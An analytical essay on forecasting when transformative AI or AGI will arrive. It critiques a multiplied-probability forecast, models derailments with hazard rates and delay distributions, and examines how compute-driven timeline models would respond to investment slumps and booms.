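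The objection is correct if the table describes a sequence in time. Sanders replied that it doesn't. The technical steps give the chance that transformative AGI would arrive by 2043 if nothing derailed it, and the other steps give the chance that nothing does. In symbols,

P(AGI by 2043) = P(on track) × P(not derailed | on track)

where "on track" means that AGI would arrive by the deadline without a derailment. A war in 2027 can therefore count against AGI that would otherwise have arrived in 2042.

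The critic had anticipated this answer and thought it inconsistent, because the paper sometimes assumes that AGI already exists when it discusses derailments such as engineered pandemics. Sanders replied that expensive AGI would come well before affordable AGI, and could make the world more dangerous for years before anyone could afford to use it for most jobs. That seems a good answer, and the critic appeared to accept the clarified structure. However, the paper's summary table makes the misreading easy, because its heading describes each forecast as conditional on the prior steps "being achieved".

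Even after the clarification, the war estimate is open to question, because being on track includes a massive expansion of chip production, and a world that builds chip factories everywhere presumably depends less on Taiwan. Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that the estimate might be too high because it relied on where factories are today. If the chance of derailment by war were half as large, the final answer would be 0.49%.

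The same critic argued that rapid technical progress is evidence against heavy regulation, since regulation would have slowed the progress down. This is a weaker point under Sanders' reading. If "on track" means only that AGI would arrive without a derailment, a strict law doesn't take the world off track. It just prevents AGI from arriving. The critic later said that the 70% for regulation might be reasonable after all. (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also think that approaching AGI makes regulation likelier, which pushes the other way.)

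### Disasters that come together

Another reader doubted that wars, pandemics and depressions are separate risks. The First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War look more like a chain of causes than independent events. If disasters tend to happen together, a future without any is more likely, and multiplying the separate chances makes the forecast too pessimistic.

Sanders replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century or so seemed fairly independent to him. The history is a poor guide either way, because it contains only a handful of events. He had a better reply, which was that he and Allyn-Feuer had tried to estimate each risk on the assumption that the others did not occur. Multiplication is then exactly right, however strongly the disasters are connected:

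P(no war and no depression) = P(no war) × P(no depression | no war)

It is questionable whether anyone can really make such estimates. The historical rate of depressions includes depressions caused by wars, and a forecaster who starts from that rate would need to know how many of these there were to remove them.

The possible error is limited because the chance of avoiding all five derailments can't be higher than the 70% chance of avoiding the likeliest one. If the five overlapped as much as possible, the final answer would be 0.74% instead of 0.40%. If only war, pandemic and depression overlapped, it would be 0.47%. Overlap would therefore less than double the answer here, though it could matter a great deal in a forecast whose technical steps were likely to succeed.

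### Whether ten factors are too many

Many readers dismissed the whole calculation as an example of what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". In this fallacy, a forecaster lists the stages on the way to some outcome, gives each a modest probability and multiplies the probabilities. With enough stages, almost any outcome looks impossible, including ones that have happened.

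Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this objection and admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number. They say the method fails in two circumstances: when the forecaster overlooks other routes to the outcome, and when the later estimates don't take full account of earlier successes. They believe they avoided both mistakes. As a check, they applied the same method to 2100 and got 41%, so it doesn't always return a tiny number. For ten factors to multiply to 41%, they must average about 91%, whereas the factors for 2043 average about 58%. (These are geometric averages, which suit numbers that someone is going to multiply.)

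The check shows that the method can produce a high probability, but not that the estimates for 2043 are high enough. Small errors in the same direction compound quickly. If all five technical estimates should be a quarter higher, so that 60% becomes 75% and 16% becomes 20%, the final probability triples to 1.2%. This error is easy to make because people imagining a world with cheap AGI and cheap robots tend to picture something rather like the present.

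A defender of the method pointed out that businesses often use it to predict what share of a website's visitors will become customers, and that it works fairly well. But a business can count how many people completed each stage last month, and nobody has counts like those for the invention of AGI.

The more serious criticism is that the forecast treats some steps as separate requirements when progress on one can make up for a shortfall in another. Better algorithms, for example, can make up for scarce chips. Suppose that AGI needs a 10,000-fold improvement in effective compute, and that algorithms and hardware will each independently contribute a factor of either 10 or 1,000, with equal chances. A forecaster who requires at least a hundredfold improvement from each will give AGI a 25% chance. The true chance is 75%, because a thousandfold gain from either is enough even if the other contributes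 only a tenfold gain.

One critic asked what the 60% for algorithms could mean, since more computing power can make up for an inefficient method. Sanders explained that it was the chance of having algorithms that learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and compute. But what counts as "realistic" depends on how many chips exist and what they cost, which two other steps cover. The paper makes some allowance for the trade-off between algorithms and computing power by averaging over a wide range of computing needs when it estimates the growth in chips and power, but it is hard to tell from ten headline numbers whether that allowance is enough.

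The critic extended the argument to wars, arguing that a war only makes AGI harder to build and so shouldn't be a separate hurdle. Sanders's position was stronger here. The 70% was the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, not the chance of peace, and an event defined by its effect on the deadline can be a factor in the product. The forecast still has no matching factor for events that speed AGI up, and Sanders agreed that it would be very reasonable to add one.

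### The technical factors since 2023

The 60% estimate for algorithms has become harder to defend. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not set it higher partly because AI scientists had long expected progress too soon. Since then, some prominent forecasts have underestimated progress. For example, experts gave AI less than a 9% chance of reaching the olympiad gold standard, which it did in 2025. Even in 2023, Sanders thought estimates above 60% were completely reasonable.

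The 16% for running costs was the most disputed number at the time, and it looks worse now. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the paper appeared, already wrote text for much less than $25 an hour. One critic tested the brain estimate against self-driving cars. If driving uses 1% of the brain, the estimate implies that a car needs at least 10^18 operations per second, but the cars on the road used about 10^14. Sanders said he would have been surprised by this but not stunned, and that the cars still performed badly in unfamiliar places. He said he could be persuaded to lower the brain estimate somewhat, and calculated that lowering it by a factor of 10 to 100 would raise the 16% by 10 to 20 percentage points.

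The 46% for chips and power is probably low as well, because forecasters such as Halstead have had to raise their projections of spending on AI infrastructure within a year.

The 40% for fast learning has held up better. Olympiad problems and much of programming resemble Go in that a computer can easily check an answer, so success there roughly fits Sanders' argument. That success is little evidence about jobs that require slow feedback from customers, patients or children. Progress in mathematics is also a poor test of the 60% for robots. Sanders' evidence was that companies rarely use remote-controlled robots, although plenty of people would operate one for low pay. This suggests the robot's body is a problem even when a human supplies the intelligence.

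He also said in advance that self-driving cars would give him a strong reason to expect AGI sooner if they could quickly learn the roads and rules of new countries. Self-driving taxis all over the United States by 2030 would not change his view of AGI if they remained rare elsewhere.

The deepest disagreement in 2023 was over how much AI would speed up its own development. Sanders argued that automating half the work at OpenAI, which then had about 400 employees, would be like having 800. He considered this useful but not "path-breaking", because researchers would still have to wait for computing power. METR researchers have estimated that development at Anthropic is now very roughly twice as fast, which may be close to the situation he described. If so, it has arrived with about seventeen years left before his deadline, and development may speed up further.

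A rough version of these changes raises algorithms to 90%, running costs to 36% (the top of Sanders' range) and chips and power to 70%, and leaves learning and robots unchanged. The five technical steps then multiply to 5.4%, and the five derailments reduce this to 2.1%. The derailments now remove more than three percentage points, up from less than one. But the same changes make AGI more likely to arrive with years to spare, so the 38% chance of avoiding derailment is now too low. Correcting it would require estimates of how long the derailments would delay AGI, which the ten factors don't include.

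## The arithmetic of interruptions

To account for delays, a forecaster can replace the single derailment factor with four estimates. The undisturbed arrival date is when AGI would arrive if nothing interrupted progress. The hazard rate is the chance per year of an interruption, given that none has happened yet. The delay distribution gives the probabilities of different lengths of delay after an interruption. The never-arrives share is the probability that AGI never arrives, perhaps because it is impossible or permanently banned.

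Readers who become more optimistic about the technology can then move the arrival date earlier without changing their views about war. The risk of derailment falls automatically because there is less time for an interruption.

### From a yearly rate to a total chance

If the hazard rate is constant, the chance that something interrupts progress before AGI arrives is

P(at least one interruption before arrival) = 1 − exp(−hT)

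Here h is the hazard rate written as a decimal (0.03 for 3% a year) and T is the number of years until the undisturbed arrival date. The chance of getting through all T years without an interruption is exp(−hT), which means e (about 2.718) raised to the power −hT. If the risk in each month is h/12, the chance of no interruption in T years is (1 − h/12) raised to the power 12T. As the periods shrink from months to days to seconds, the result approaches exp(−hT).

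At 3% a year, the chance of an interruption is about 14% over 5 years and 45% over 20. Multiplying 3% by 20 gives 60%, which is too high because it counts futures with two or three interruptions more than once. The error is small when the risk is small. For example, the formula lowers the 10% chance of a severe depression in the previous forecast to 9.5%.

Forecasters can also run the formula backwards to get a rate from a total chance P:

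h = −ln(1 − P) ÷ T

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the 40% chance of severe war that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use for roughly twenty years, this gives about 2.6% a year, and so the 12% over five years mentioned earlier.

### Short delays, long delays and bans

The effect of an interruption on the forecast depends on how long the delay lasts. Suppose that, without outside events, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, and that each year there is a 3% chance that an interruption starts, with at most one in total. In about a quarter of futures, an interruption then starts before AGI would have arrived. This is lower than the 45% chance of an interruption within 20 years because in most futures AGI would arrive well before year 20. The table compares what happens if every interruption causes a two-year delay, a ten-year delay or a permanent ban.

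| Effect of an interruption | Median wait | Mean wait | Years until 90% chance of arrival | Chance within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 10 years | 18 | 75% |
| Two-year delay | 10.5 years | 10.5 years | 18.8 | 72% |
| Ten-year delay | 11.8 years | 12.5 years | 25.1 | 62% |
| Permanent ban | 11.9 years | infinite | never | 60% |

The ten-year delay and the permanent ban have almost the same effect on the median, because either one moves most of the interrupted futures past year 12. Two forecasters who disagree about which to expect could publish medians about a month apart.

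The mean, unlike the median, depends on how late AGI arrives in the late futures. With a permanent ban, the mean is infinite because AGI never arrives in a quarter of the futures. This is one reason forecasters usually quote medians.

Rare, long delays widen the gap between the effect on the mean and the effect on the median. Suppose the only risk is a 5% chance of a fifty-year delay, whatever the undisturbed date. This adds 2.5 years to the mean, about as much as the ten-year delays in the table, but moves the median by only about half a year, compared with 1.8 years for the ten-year delays. Its main effect is to put 5% of the probability more than fifty years away.

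For someone with a deadline, what matters is how much time would be left over. If AGI would arrive in year T and the deadline is year L, then

P(missing the deadline) = [1 − exp(−hT)] × P(delay longer than L − T)

In an invented example, 60% of interruptions delay AGI by one year, 25% by five years, 10% by twenty years and 5% permanently. The hazard rate is again 3% and the deadline is 20 years away. If AGI would otherwise arrive in year 5, only a delay of more than 15 years would make it miss the deadline, and the chance of that is 14% × 15%, or about 2%. If it would otherwise arrive in year 18, any delay of more than two years would make it miss, and the chance is 42% × 40%, or about 17%. A single derailment factor would therefore have to be 98% for a forecaster who expects AGI in year 5 and 83% for one who expects it in year 18, even if they agree about every outside event.

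### Why delay lengths are hard to estimate

Historians can count wars and depressions, but an event can delay AGI by more or less time than it lasts. A one-year war that destroyed chip factories could delay AGI by five years. A five-year ban on large training runs could delay it by only two if researchers kept improving their algorithms and used the improvements as soon as the ban ended.

*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives one of the few published opinions on how long such delays might last, though it covers a later stage, the gap between the invention of very capable AI and its spread through the economy. The post attributes to regulation much of its probability of a gap longer than three years and almost all of its probability of a gap longer than ten. It also points out that regulation has delayed the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

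One company's experience isn't enough to establish a distribution of delays, and a city's slowness in licensing taxis is poor evidence of how a government would act if it wanted to stop a laboratory. But the post separates moderate delays from very long ones, which a single probability of "derailment by regulation" can't do.

### When the rate isn't constant

Published risk forecasts usually give a total chance by some date, which modellers must convert into yearly rates. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, does this for pandemics, using forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants estimated the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster gave 0.25% by 2030, 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. The median domain expert gave 1.22%, 8%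 and 10.25% for the same dates.

The average rate between two dates is

h = ln[(1 − P₁) ÷ (1 − P₂)] ÷ (years between them)

where P₁ is the total chance by the earlier date and P₂ the total chance by the later one. Counting from 2022, when the tournament took place, the forecasts imply these rates:

| | 2022–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.03% a year | 0.06% a year | 0.05% a year |
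| Domain experts | 0.15% a year | 0.36% a year | 0.05% a year |

The experts' annual rate more than doubles after 2030, then falls to about a seventh of that level. A modeller who used only their estimate of 10.25% by 2100 and assumed a constant rate would get 0.14% a year. That is less than half the annual rate the experts estimate for 2030 to 2050, when many forecasters expect AGI.

The fall may reflect the "time of perils" Clancy describes, which begins when engineered pandemics become feasible. Clancy also discusses whether later science could make that period safer. But the rates come from group medians, and the median person may differ between dates. The rates could also fall because people don't think very hard about the difference between 2050 and 2100.

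Adding the tournament's figures for natural pathogens to these rates puts the chance of a pandemic this deadly by 2043 at about 2% according to superforecasters and 9% according to experts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that a pandemic derails AGI at 10%, which is higher than either, even though many pandemics wouldn't delay AGI past the deadline. Their estimate looks high, even allowing for the milder pandemics they may have had in mind and their assumption that biotechnology is more accessible in a world close to AGI.

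If the rate changes over time, hT in the original formula becomes the sum of the rates for each year. A short timeline can then offer much less protection, because the risk may be concentrated in the early years. If half of the war risk in the 40% example falls in the first five years, perhaps because of tension over Taiwan, the chance of war in those years is 23% instead of 12%. The sum is harder to calculate when the rate rises with AI's own capabilities, because it also depends on the technical forecast.

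Clustering causes a different error. Suppose interruptions still occur at an average rate of 3% a year but come in threes, with a war bringing on a depression and then a ban. Crises then begin at a rate of only 1% a year, and the chance of at least one in 20 years is 18% rather than 45%, but each crisis delays AGI three times. If the delays are additive, clustering leaves the mean about the same, brings the median closer and makes the tail longer.

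Forecasters may also be unsure of the rate of interruptions. If it is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year, the average is 3%, but the chance of an interruption in 20 years is 41%, compared with 45% if the rate were known to be 3%. Ten years without an interruption would be evidence for the lower rate, and the average estimate should fall to about 2.6%.

### A hazard rate for AGI itself

The best-known timeline model built on a yearly chance applies the same reasoning to the arrival of AGI, defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asks what someone should believe about AGI's arrival if they had been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and had heard only how much effort was going into the field and that AGI hadn't arrived.

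Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that could produce AGI, with a fixed but unknown chance of success. He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. After 64 years of failure, the rule gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejects these estimates because the rule also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten.

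He therefore chooses the first-year chance himself, by comparing AGI with other ambitious research goals. His central value is 1 in 300, and he considers anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable. The chance of success in the next year, after n failed years, is then

P(AGI next year) = 1 ÷ (300 + n)

In 2020, after 64 years without AGI, the estimated annual chance of achieving it was 1 in 364, or about 0.27%. The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 was about 4%. Failure to date lowers the annual estimate only slightly, because someone who started at 1 in 300 did not expect quick success.

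Counting calendar years ignores the growth of the field, so Davidson also defines a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total research effort or in the compute used to develop AI. Both were growing fast, so there would be many more trials before 2036, and the central estimates rise to 8% and 15%, respectively. Combining all three definitions, he estimates 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

These figures are low by current standards because the method deliberately ignores everything AI systems have learned to do. Davidson presents them as a starting point for people to adjust. They are also imprecise, ranging from 1% to 18% for 2036.

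This framework could easily account for an interruption, since a year without research isn't a trial. With calendar-year trials, a six-year halt before 2036 would leave ten trials instead of sixteen and cut the chance of AGI from 4.2% to 2.7%. But the inputs to Davidson's central estimate don't include a chance of such a halt.

One can also combine his rate with a separate rate for interruptions. If AGI arrives at a constant rate a and interruptions at a constant rate h, the chance that AGI comes first is a ÷ (a + h). With yearly rates of 0.27% for AGI and 3% for interruptions, that chance is about 8%. Raising the AGI rate to 10%, which implies a median wait of about seven years, increases it to 77%.

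### Futures in which AGI never comes

Unless it sets aside some probability that AGI never arrives, Davidson's model implies that AGI is certain to come eventually if research effort keeps growing. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, however, the model gives a 20% chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years of effort and a 6% chance that it takes more than 5,000.

He therefore includes a probability that AGI is impossible, which starts at 10% in his central estimate and rises with each year that nobody builds it. In a version that starts at 20%, it reaches 23% by 2020 if the first-year chance of success was 1 in 300. It reaches 67% if that chance was 1 in 10, because someone that optimistic would find 64 years of failure very surprising.

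Davidson's 10% covers the chance that AGI is technically impossible and doesn't include the risk of a permanent ban. The failure to build AGI so far is some evidence that it's impossible, but it isn't evidence of a permanent ban in the same way, because governments had little reason to ban AGI in 1970.

Other models leave some probability beyond their last date. The biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, estimates how much computation transformative AI needs by comparing it with the computation nature used to produce intelligence. According to Epoch AI, the model gives a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The remaining 22% includes the chance that it arrives after 2100, so it isn't the probability that it never arrives. That 22% presumably reflects the chance that the computing needs are very large, rather than any estimate of war or regulation,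 because the model works from computing needs.

Many newer models are simulations. The modeller draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. Some runs may never reach the milestone, and the modeller has to keep them when calculating the median. In the permanent-ban example, the median wait across all futures is 11.9 years. If the modeller drops the futures with a ban, the median falls to 8.5 years, which is shorter than the 10 years it would be with no risk of a ban. A ban has more time to stop slow projects than fast ones, so the remaining futures are disproportionately fast. LEAP's median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it can mislead readers in a similar way.

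A simpler shortcut is to set every input to its median and run the model once. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* warns that the resulting date can differ significantly from the median of the full simulation. Interruptions would make this problem worse, because if only a quarter of futures have one, the median delay is zero and the single run leaves interruptions out. In the ten-year-delay example, the single run would give a wait of 10 years and the full simulation 11.8.

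None of the well-known timeline models appears to include both an explicit interruption rate and a delay distribution. The closest match may be *Singularity Forecaster*, an anonymous web tool whose simulation includes "alignment moratoriums" among the barriers to AGI. An anonymous tool is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, but it shows that a simulation can include pauses. Defending a particular set of delay lengths is harder than programming them, which may be why the better-known models leave pauses out.

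## Investment booms and busts in models driven by computing power

A model that projects AI companies' spending does not need a separate hazard rate for recessions. The modeller can lower spending for a few years to represent a recession, or raise it to represent a boom, and see how far the forecast date moves. Four well-known models project this spending: Cotra's biological anchors (2020), Davidson's full takeoff model (2023), and Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) and GATE (2025).

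### When the lines cross

The modeller first estimates how much effective compute it would take to train the AI in question with the algorithms of some base year. This is usually the most uncertain number. Cotra's starting points range from about 10^24 FLOP, roughly what a human brain performs in its first 32 years, to about 10^41 FLOP, roughly what all animal brains performed during evolution.

The next step is to project how much effective compute the largest training run will use each year. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson breaks this down as

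effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

where "software" is the efficiency of the algorithms and "FLOP per dollar" is the price-performance of the chips. The milestone becomes possible when effective compute reaches the requirement. On a chart, a rising line crosses a flat one. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes Cotra's version of the chart, in which better algorithms lower the requirement and a falling line meets a rising one. The crossing date is the same either way.

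A recession directly reduces only spending on computing power, but it could also slow chip design and AI research, since companies fund all three from the same budgets.

### Four ways to project spending

The four models differ in how they project spending and in the milestones they use. Cotra's model and the Direct Approach forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Davidson's model forecasts AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks, and GATE simulates the automation of all work in the economy.

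| Model | Path of spending | Ceiling | Does AI's success raise spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025, doubling every two years | 1% of the largest country's GDP | No |
| Full takeoff model | Rises with human investment and with GDP | Higher than Cotra's | Yes |
| Direct Approach | $61 million on the largest training run in 2023, growing 146% to 246% a year | 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output | No |
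| GATE | $200 billion a year on all AI compute at the start of 2025, then whatever is optimal | None as a share of output | Yes |

Cotra based her ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggest that a government might spend 0.75% of GDP a year for about four years. She raised this to 1% for five years because transformative AI would be more valuable. If the final training run accounts for a fifth of the project's total cost, it can cost up to 1% of one year's GDP. In 2020 dollars, which Cotra's model uses, American GDP was about $24 trillion in 2025. If it grows 3% a year, her spending path reaches the ceiling around 2042, at roughly $400 billion.

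*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that Cotra uses point estimates for some inputs, so her final distribution leaves out uncertainty about them. She projects spending along a single path, so none of the scenarios behind her median includes a crash or a boom in spending.

Cotra separately listed regulation, a global catastrophe and an "AI winter" (a collapse of interest and funding) among the reasons why transformative AI might come later than the model's median of 2052. She also listed reasons why it might come sooner, such as a cheaper technical route. She guessed that the two lists roughly cancelled out, and rounded the median to 2050. In this adjustment, the chance of a bust is offset mostly by the chance of technical luck, since the reasons for an earlier date don't include an investment boom.

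Epoch AI's Direct Approach model simulates thousands of paths instead of projecting a single line. Each simulation draws one growth rate for spending and another for the world economy, then keeps both for the rest of the century. Spending grows more slowly as it approaches the ceiling, but never because of a recession. A simulation can therefore represent decades of weak growth, but not a crash followed by a recovery.

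Epoch AI describes the Direct Approach as "fundamentally extrapolative" and says its results are not the authors' all-things-considered views. Its description of the model doesn't mention war, regulation or a financial crash. The model's median of 2029 is best read as a forecast that assumes past trends in spending, chips and algorithms continue.

Davidson's model has a feedback loop in which AI automates more work, GDP rises, and the richer economy can spend more on training runs. AI also speeds up research on chips and algorithms. In his best-guess case, progress from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them takes about 12 years if driven only by human investment, and about five years with AI's own contribution.

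The feedback makes the model more sensitive to a slump, because a smaller training run automates less work, which leaves less money and less research for the next one. But the model includes a slump only if a user adds one. Davidson says in his summary that the framework ignores the lag between developing and deploying AI, as well as "other delays". He later used his judgment to adjust the results, partly for lags in training and deployment. This left the median time from 20% to 100% automation at about three years but raised the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 20.

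Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for AGI, ten years earlier than Cotra's framework with the same training requirements. He attributes the difference to a higher limit on spending, speed-ups from automation, and the possibility of using huge amounts of compute to run AI systems.

### An investor who never panics

Spending responds most strongly in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). Each year, an imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner foresees the enormous value of automating all work, so with the default settings it immediately invests 20% of world output in AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year.

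No one is spending close to that amount. Epoch AI calls the result unrealistic and recommends using the model only to understand the general dynamics. Its documentation describes the results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions.

In *GATE*, expanding compute quickly carries an extra cost that by default rises with the fourth power of investment, so doubling the pace of investment multiplies that cost by 16. The model's planner still invests because the expected reward is so large.

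An optional setting makes the planner unsure whether more compute will keep automating more work, so it invests more cautiously until the evidence comes in. However, compute eventually automates everything in every run, so the doubts are always mistaken. The setting can represent investors who are too timid, but not a bubble in which investors expect too much and lose their money.

That omission is serious because disappointment with AI is an obvious way for a bust to start. Such a bust would be endogenous, and more likely in worlds where AGI was far off anyway. Applying the same chance of a bust to fast and slow worlds would therefore overstate the risk that a bust prevents AGI from arriving early. A banking crisis unrelated to AI, by contrast, could interrupt fast progress as easily as slow progress.

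GATE users can represent some kinds of regulation by capping the size of training runs or taxing chip purchases. They can't yet model rules that stop AI from doing the work of, for example, judges and lawyers, which the paper leaves to future versions. The paper's long list of limitations doesn't include war or recession.

Adding frictions makes the results look more reasonable, but it may just force the model to give the answer its builders wanted. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* raises this concern about adding more bottlenecks, after comparing the default simulation with one that includes investor uncertainty, obstacles to workers changing jobs, and companies' inability to capture all the benefits of their research. A modeller who adds a recession because 2034 looks too early has the same problem.

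### A three-year slump, worked by hand

Suppose again that effective compute grows tenfold a year, with a factor of four from compute and 2.5 from algorithms. The factor of four arises because spending on the largest training run triples each year and chips deliver a third more calculation per dollar each year. If AGI needs a million times today's effective compute, it is six years away.

If a recession halves the growth rate of spending for three years, from 200% to 100% a year, spending doubles each year instead of tripling. Effective compute then grows about 6.7-fold a year (2 × 4/3 × 2.5). After three years it has grown about 300-fold instead of 1,000-fold, which is lower by a factor of 3.4.

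Growth then returns to tenfold a year. Making up a 3.4-fold shortfall takes log 3.4 ÷ log 10, or about 0.53 years, so AGI arrives after six and a half years instead of six. In general,

delay = n × log(g ÷ g′) ÷ log G

where n is the length of the slump in years, g and g′ are the normal and reduced yearly multiples of spending, and G is the normal yearly multiple of effective compute.

A three-year slump causes a delay of only six months because spending still grows throughout it, and chips and algorithms keep improving. If algorithms had stopped improving, effective compute would normally grow only fourfold a year, and the same shortfall would take about ten and a half months to make up.

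The calculation so far assumes that the slump doesn't affect research into algorithms, but Epoch AI expects slower growth in compute to mean fewer or smaller experiments. During the slump, compute grows 2.7-fold a year instead of fourfold, which is about 71% of the normal rate on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion, algorithms improve 1.9-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. The delay then rises to ten and a half months, because algorithmic progress no longer makes up for any of the lost growth in compute.

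| Spending for three years | Algorithms unaffected | Algorithms slow or speed up with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles each year | 6 months later | 10.5 months later |
| Stays flat | 17 months later | 29 months later |
| Quadruples each year | 4.5 months earlier | 7.5 months earlier |

The last row shows a boom that raises yearly growth from 200% (tripling) to 300% (quadrupling). It brings AGI forward by less than a slump to 100% (doubling) delays it, because going from tripling to quadrupling is a smaller proportional change than going from tripling to doubling. A forecaster who thinks the boom and the slump are equally likely should therefore expect a small delay on average.

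These delays don't depend on whether AGI is six years away or sixteen, as long as it would arrive after the slump and before spending reaches a ceiling. In Cotra's model, spending reaches its ceiling in 2042, and halving its growth for three years around 2030 would postpone that by about a year and a half, to 2043 or 2044. Spending would still be at the ceiling by the median date of 2052, so the median would hardly move. The slump would delay transformative AI only in futures where it arrives early.

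A recession that permanently lowered GDP would also lower the ceiling, but not by enough to matter much. If GDP were 5% lower in 2052, the largest training run would be 5% smaller, and improvements in chips and algorithms would make up the difference in about a month.

A change in the long-run growth rate can move the forecast date much more. Epoch AI originally assumed in the Direct Approach that spending on training runs would grow 34% to 91% a year, based on the trend for the very largest runs. In October 2023 it switched to the trend for all significant runs and raised the range to 146% to 246%. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the model's previous median as 2036, and the median is now 2029. Epoch AI also revised other inputs, including the speed of algorithmic progress, so the change in spending growth doesn't explain all seven years. But the choice of which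 past training runs to extrapolate from may well have moved the date more than a three-year slump would.

### Why money takes years to become compute

The worked example assumes that a dollar spent this year buys compute this year. That was nearly true when AI companies rented their chips, but companies that want much more compute have to wait for someone to build it. Epoch AI estimates how long the wait is at different levels of investment by a single company.

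| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

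The estimates come from past projects. Chip-making equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, for example, and factories then need time to install it and reduce the share of faulty chips. New chip factories built in the United States between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years to complete, not counting permits.

Lead times limit how much computing power a late boom can add. If investors doubled their budgets in 2027, companies could get more chips by the end of the year only if factories had more to sell. Otherwise, much of the money would push up prices until new factories opened in 2031 or 2032. GATE represents these delays mainly as a cost, so the planner in the model can build faster by spending enough, but in practice quadrupling the budget for a four-year factory project wouldn't finish it in one year.

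A bust would also take time to have its full effect. Companies could cancel chip orders within months, but the data centres they already had would keep running. GATE assumes that chips wear out at a rate of 30% a year, so even if purchases stopped, about three quarters of the stock would be left after a year. A company could also protect its largest training run by giving it a bigger share of the remaining chips. The cancelled factories would matter later, when the industry recovered and companies couldn't buy as many chips as they wanted.

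Epoch AI expects lead times to slow the growth of compute even without a recession. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, because they don't know whether it will be profitable. They are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see how much money the resulting AI makes, and then decide whether to pay for the next one. The longer each expansion takes to build, the longer they wait before deciding.

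Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI made the estimate, and its compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until around 2035.

The five-year delay is less certain than the lead times. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would give a delay of about two years. Epoch AI's delay is longer because it lets the extra waits accumulate. Its main estimate is that each tenfold increase adds a year, but the same article also discusses a case in which each adds "4 months instead of 8 months".

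Companies can also build data centres faster than the typical one to two years. The AI company xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, and a government programme might shorten other projects. Investors might not need to wait for sales figures if tests of new AI systems better predicted how much customers would pay.

Lead times apply to a company's total compute rather than to its largest training run. Epoch AI thinks the leading companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by taking chips from other uses. A slowdown in investment might therefore take a while to affect the abilities of new systems, including their time horizons.

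### What companies have actually spent

Recent spending has been high by the standards of the older models but tiny by those of *GATE*. *GATE* bases its $200 billion starting point on the roughly $50 billion a quarter that major AI firms spent in 2024. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' capital spending at about $410 billion in 2025 and their planned spending for 2026 at about $725 billion.

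Spending roughly doubled in 2025 and is set to rise another 77% in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 0.7% of world output, compared with the 20% that GATE's planner would spend immediately. Even if spending kept growing 77% a year, it would not reach 10% of world output until about 2031.

Cotra's spending ceiling looks less generous than it did in 2020. She allowed a whole AI project to cost 1% of the largest country's GDP each year for five years, which was more than Apollo. The four companies plan to spend more than 2% of American GDP in 2026 alone, assuming a GDP of a little over $30 trillion in current dollars. The comparison is inexact because that money is divided among four companies and also pays for warehouses, offices and computers that run AI for customers, but the private investment boom has clearly gone well beyond what government megaprojects would suggest.

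The totals are weaker evidence of whether the projections for a single training run were right. The middle of the Direct Approach range, with spending tripling each year from $61 million in 2023, implies a run costing about $550 million in 2025 and $1.6 billion in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $6 billion on compute in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025, but those figures include experiments and serving customers. If a company's total spending roughly doubles each year, its largest run can triple in cost each year only by taking a growing share of the total, which can't continue for long.

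The AI Futures Project found that compute and algorithms had both improved faster than Davidson expected in 2023. It reports that his model gave a date of 2040 for AGI with his original settings. With newer data, the medians fall in the late 2020s or early 2030s. It isn't clear how much of the change comes from the investment boom and how much from better algorithms.

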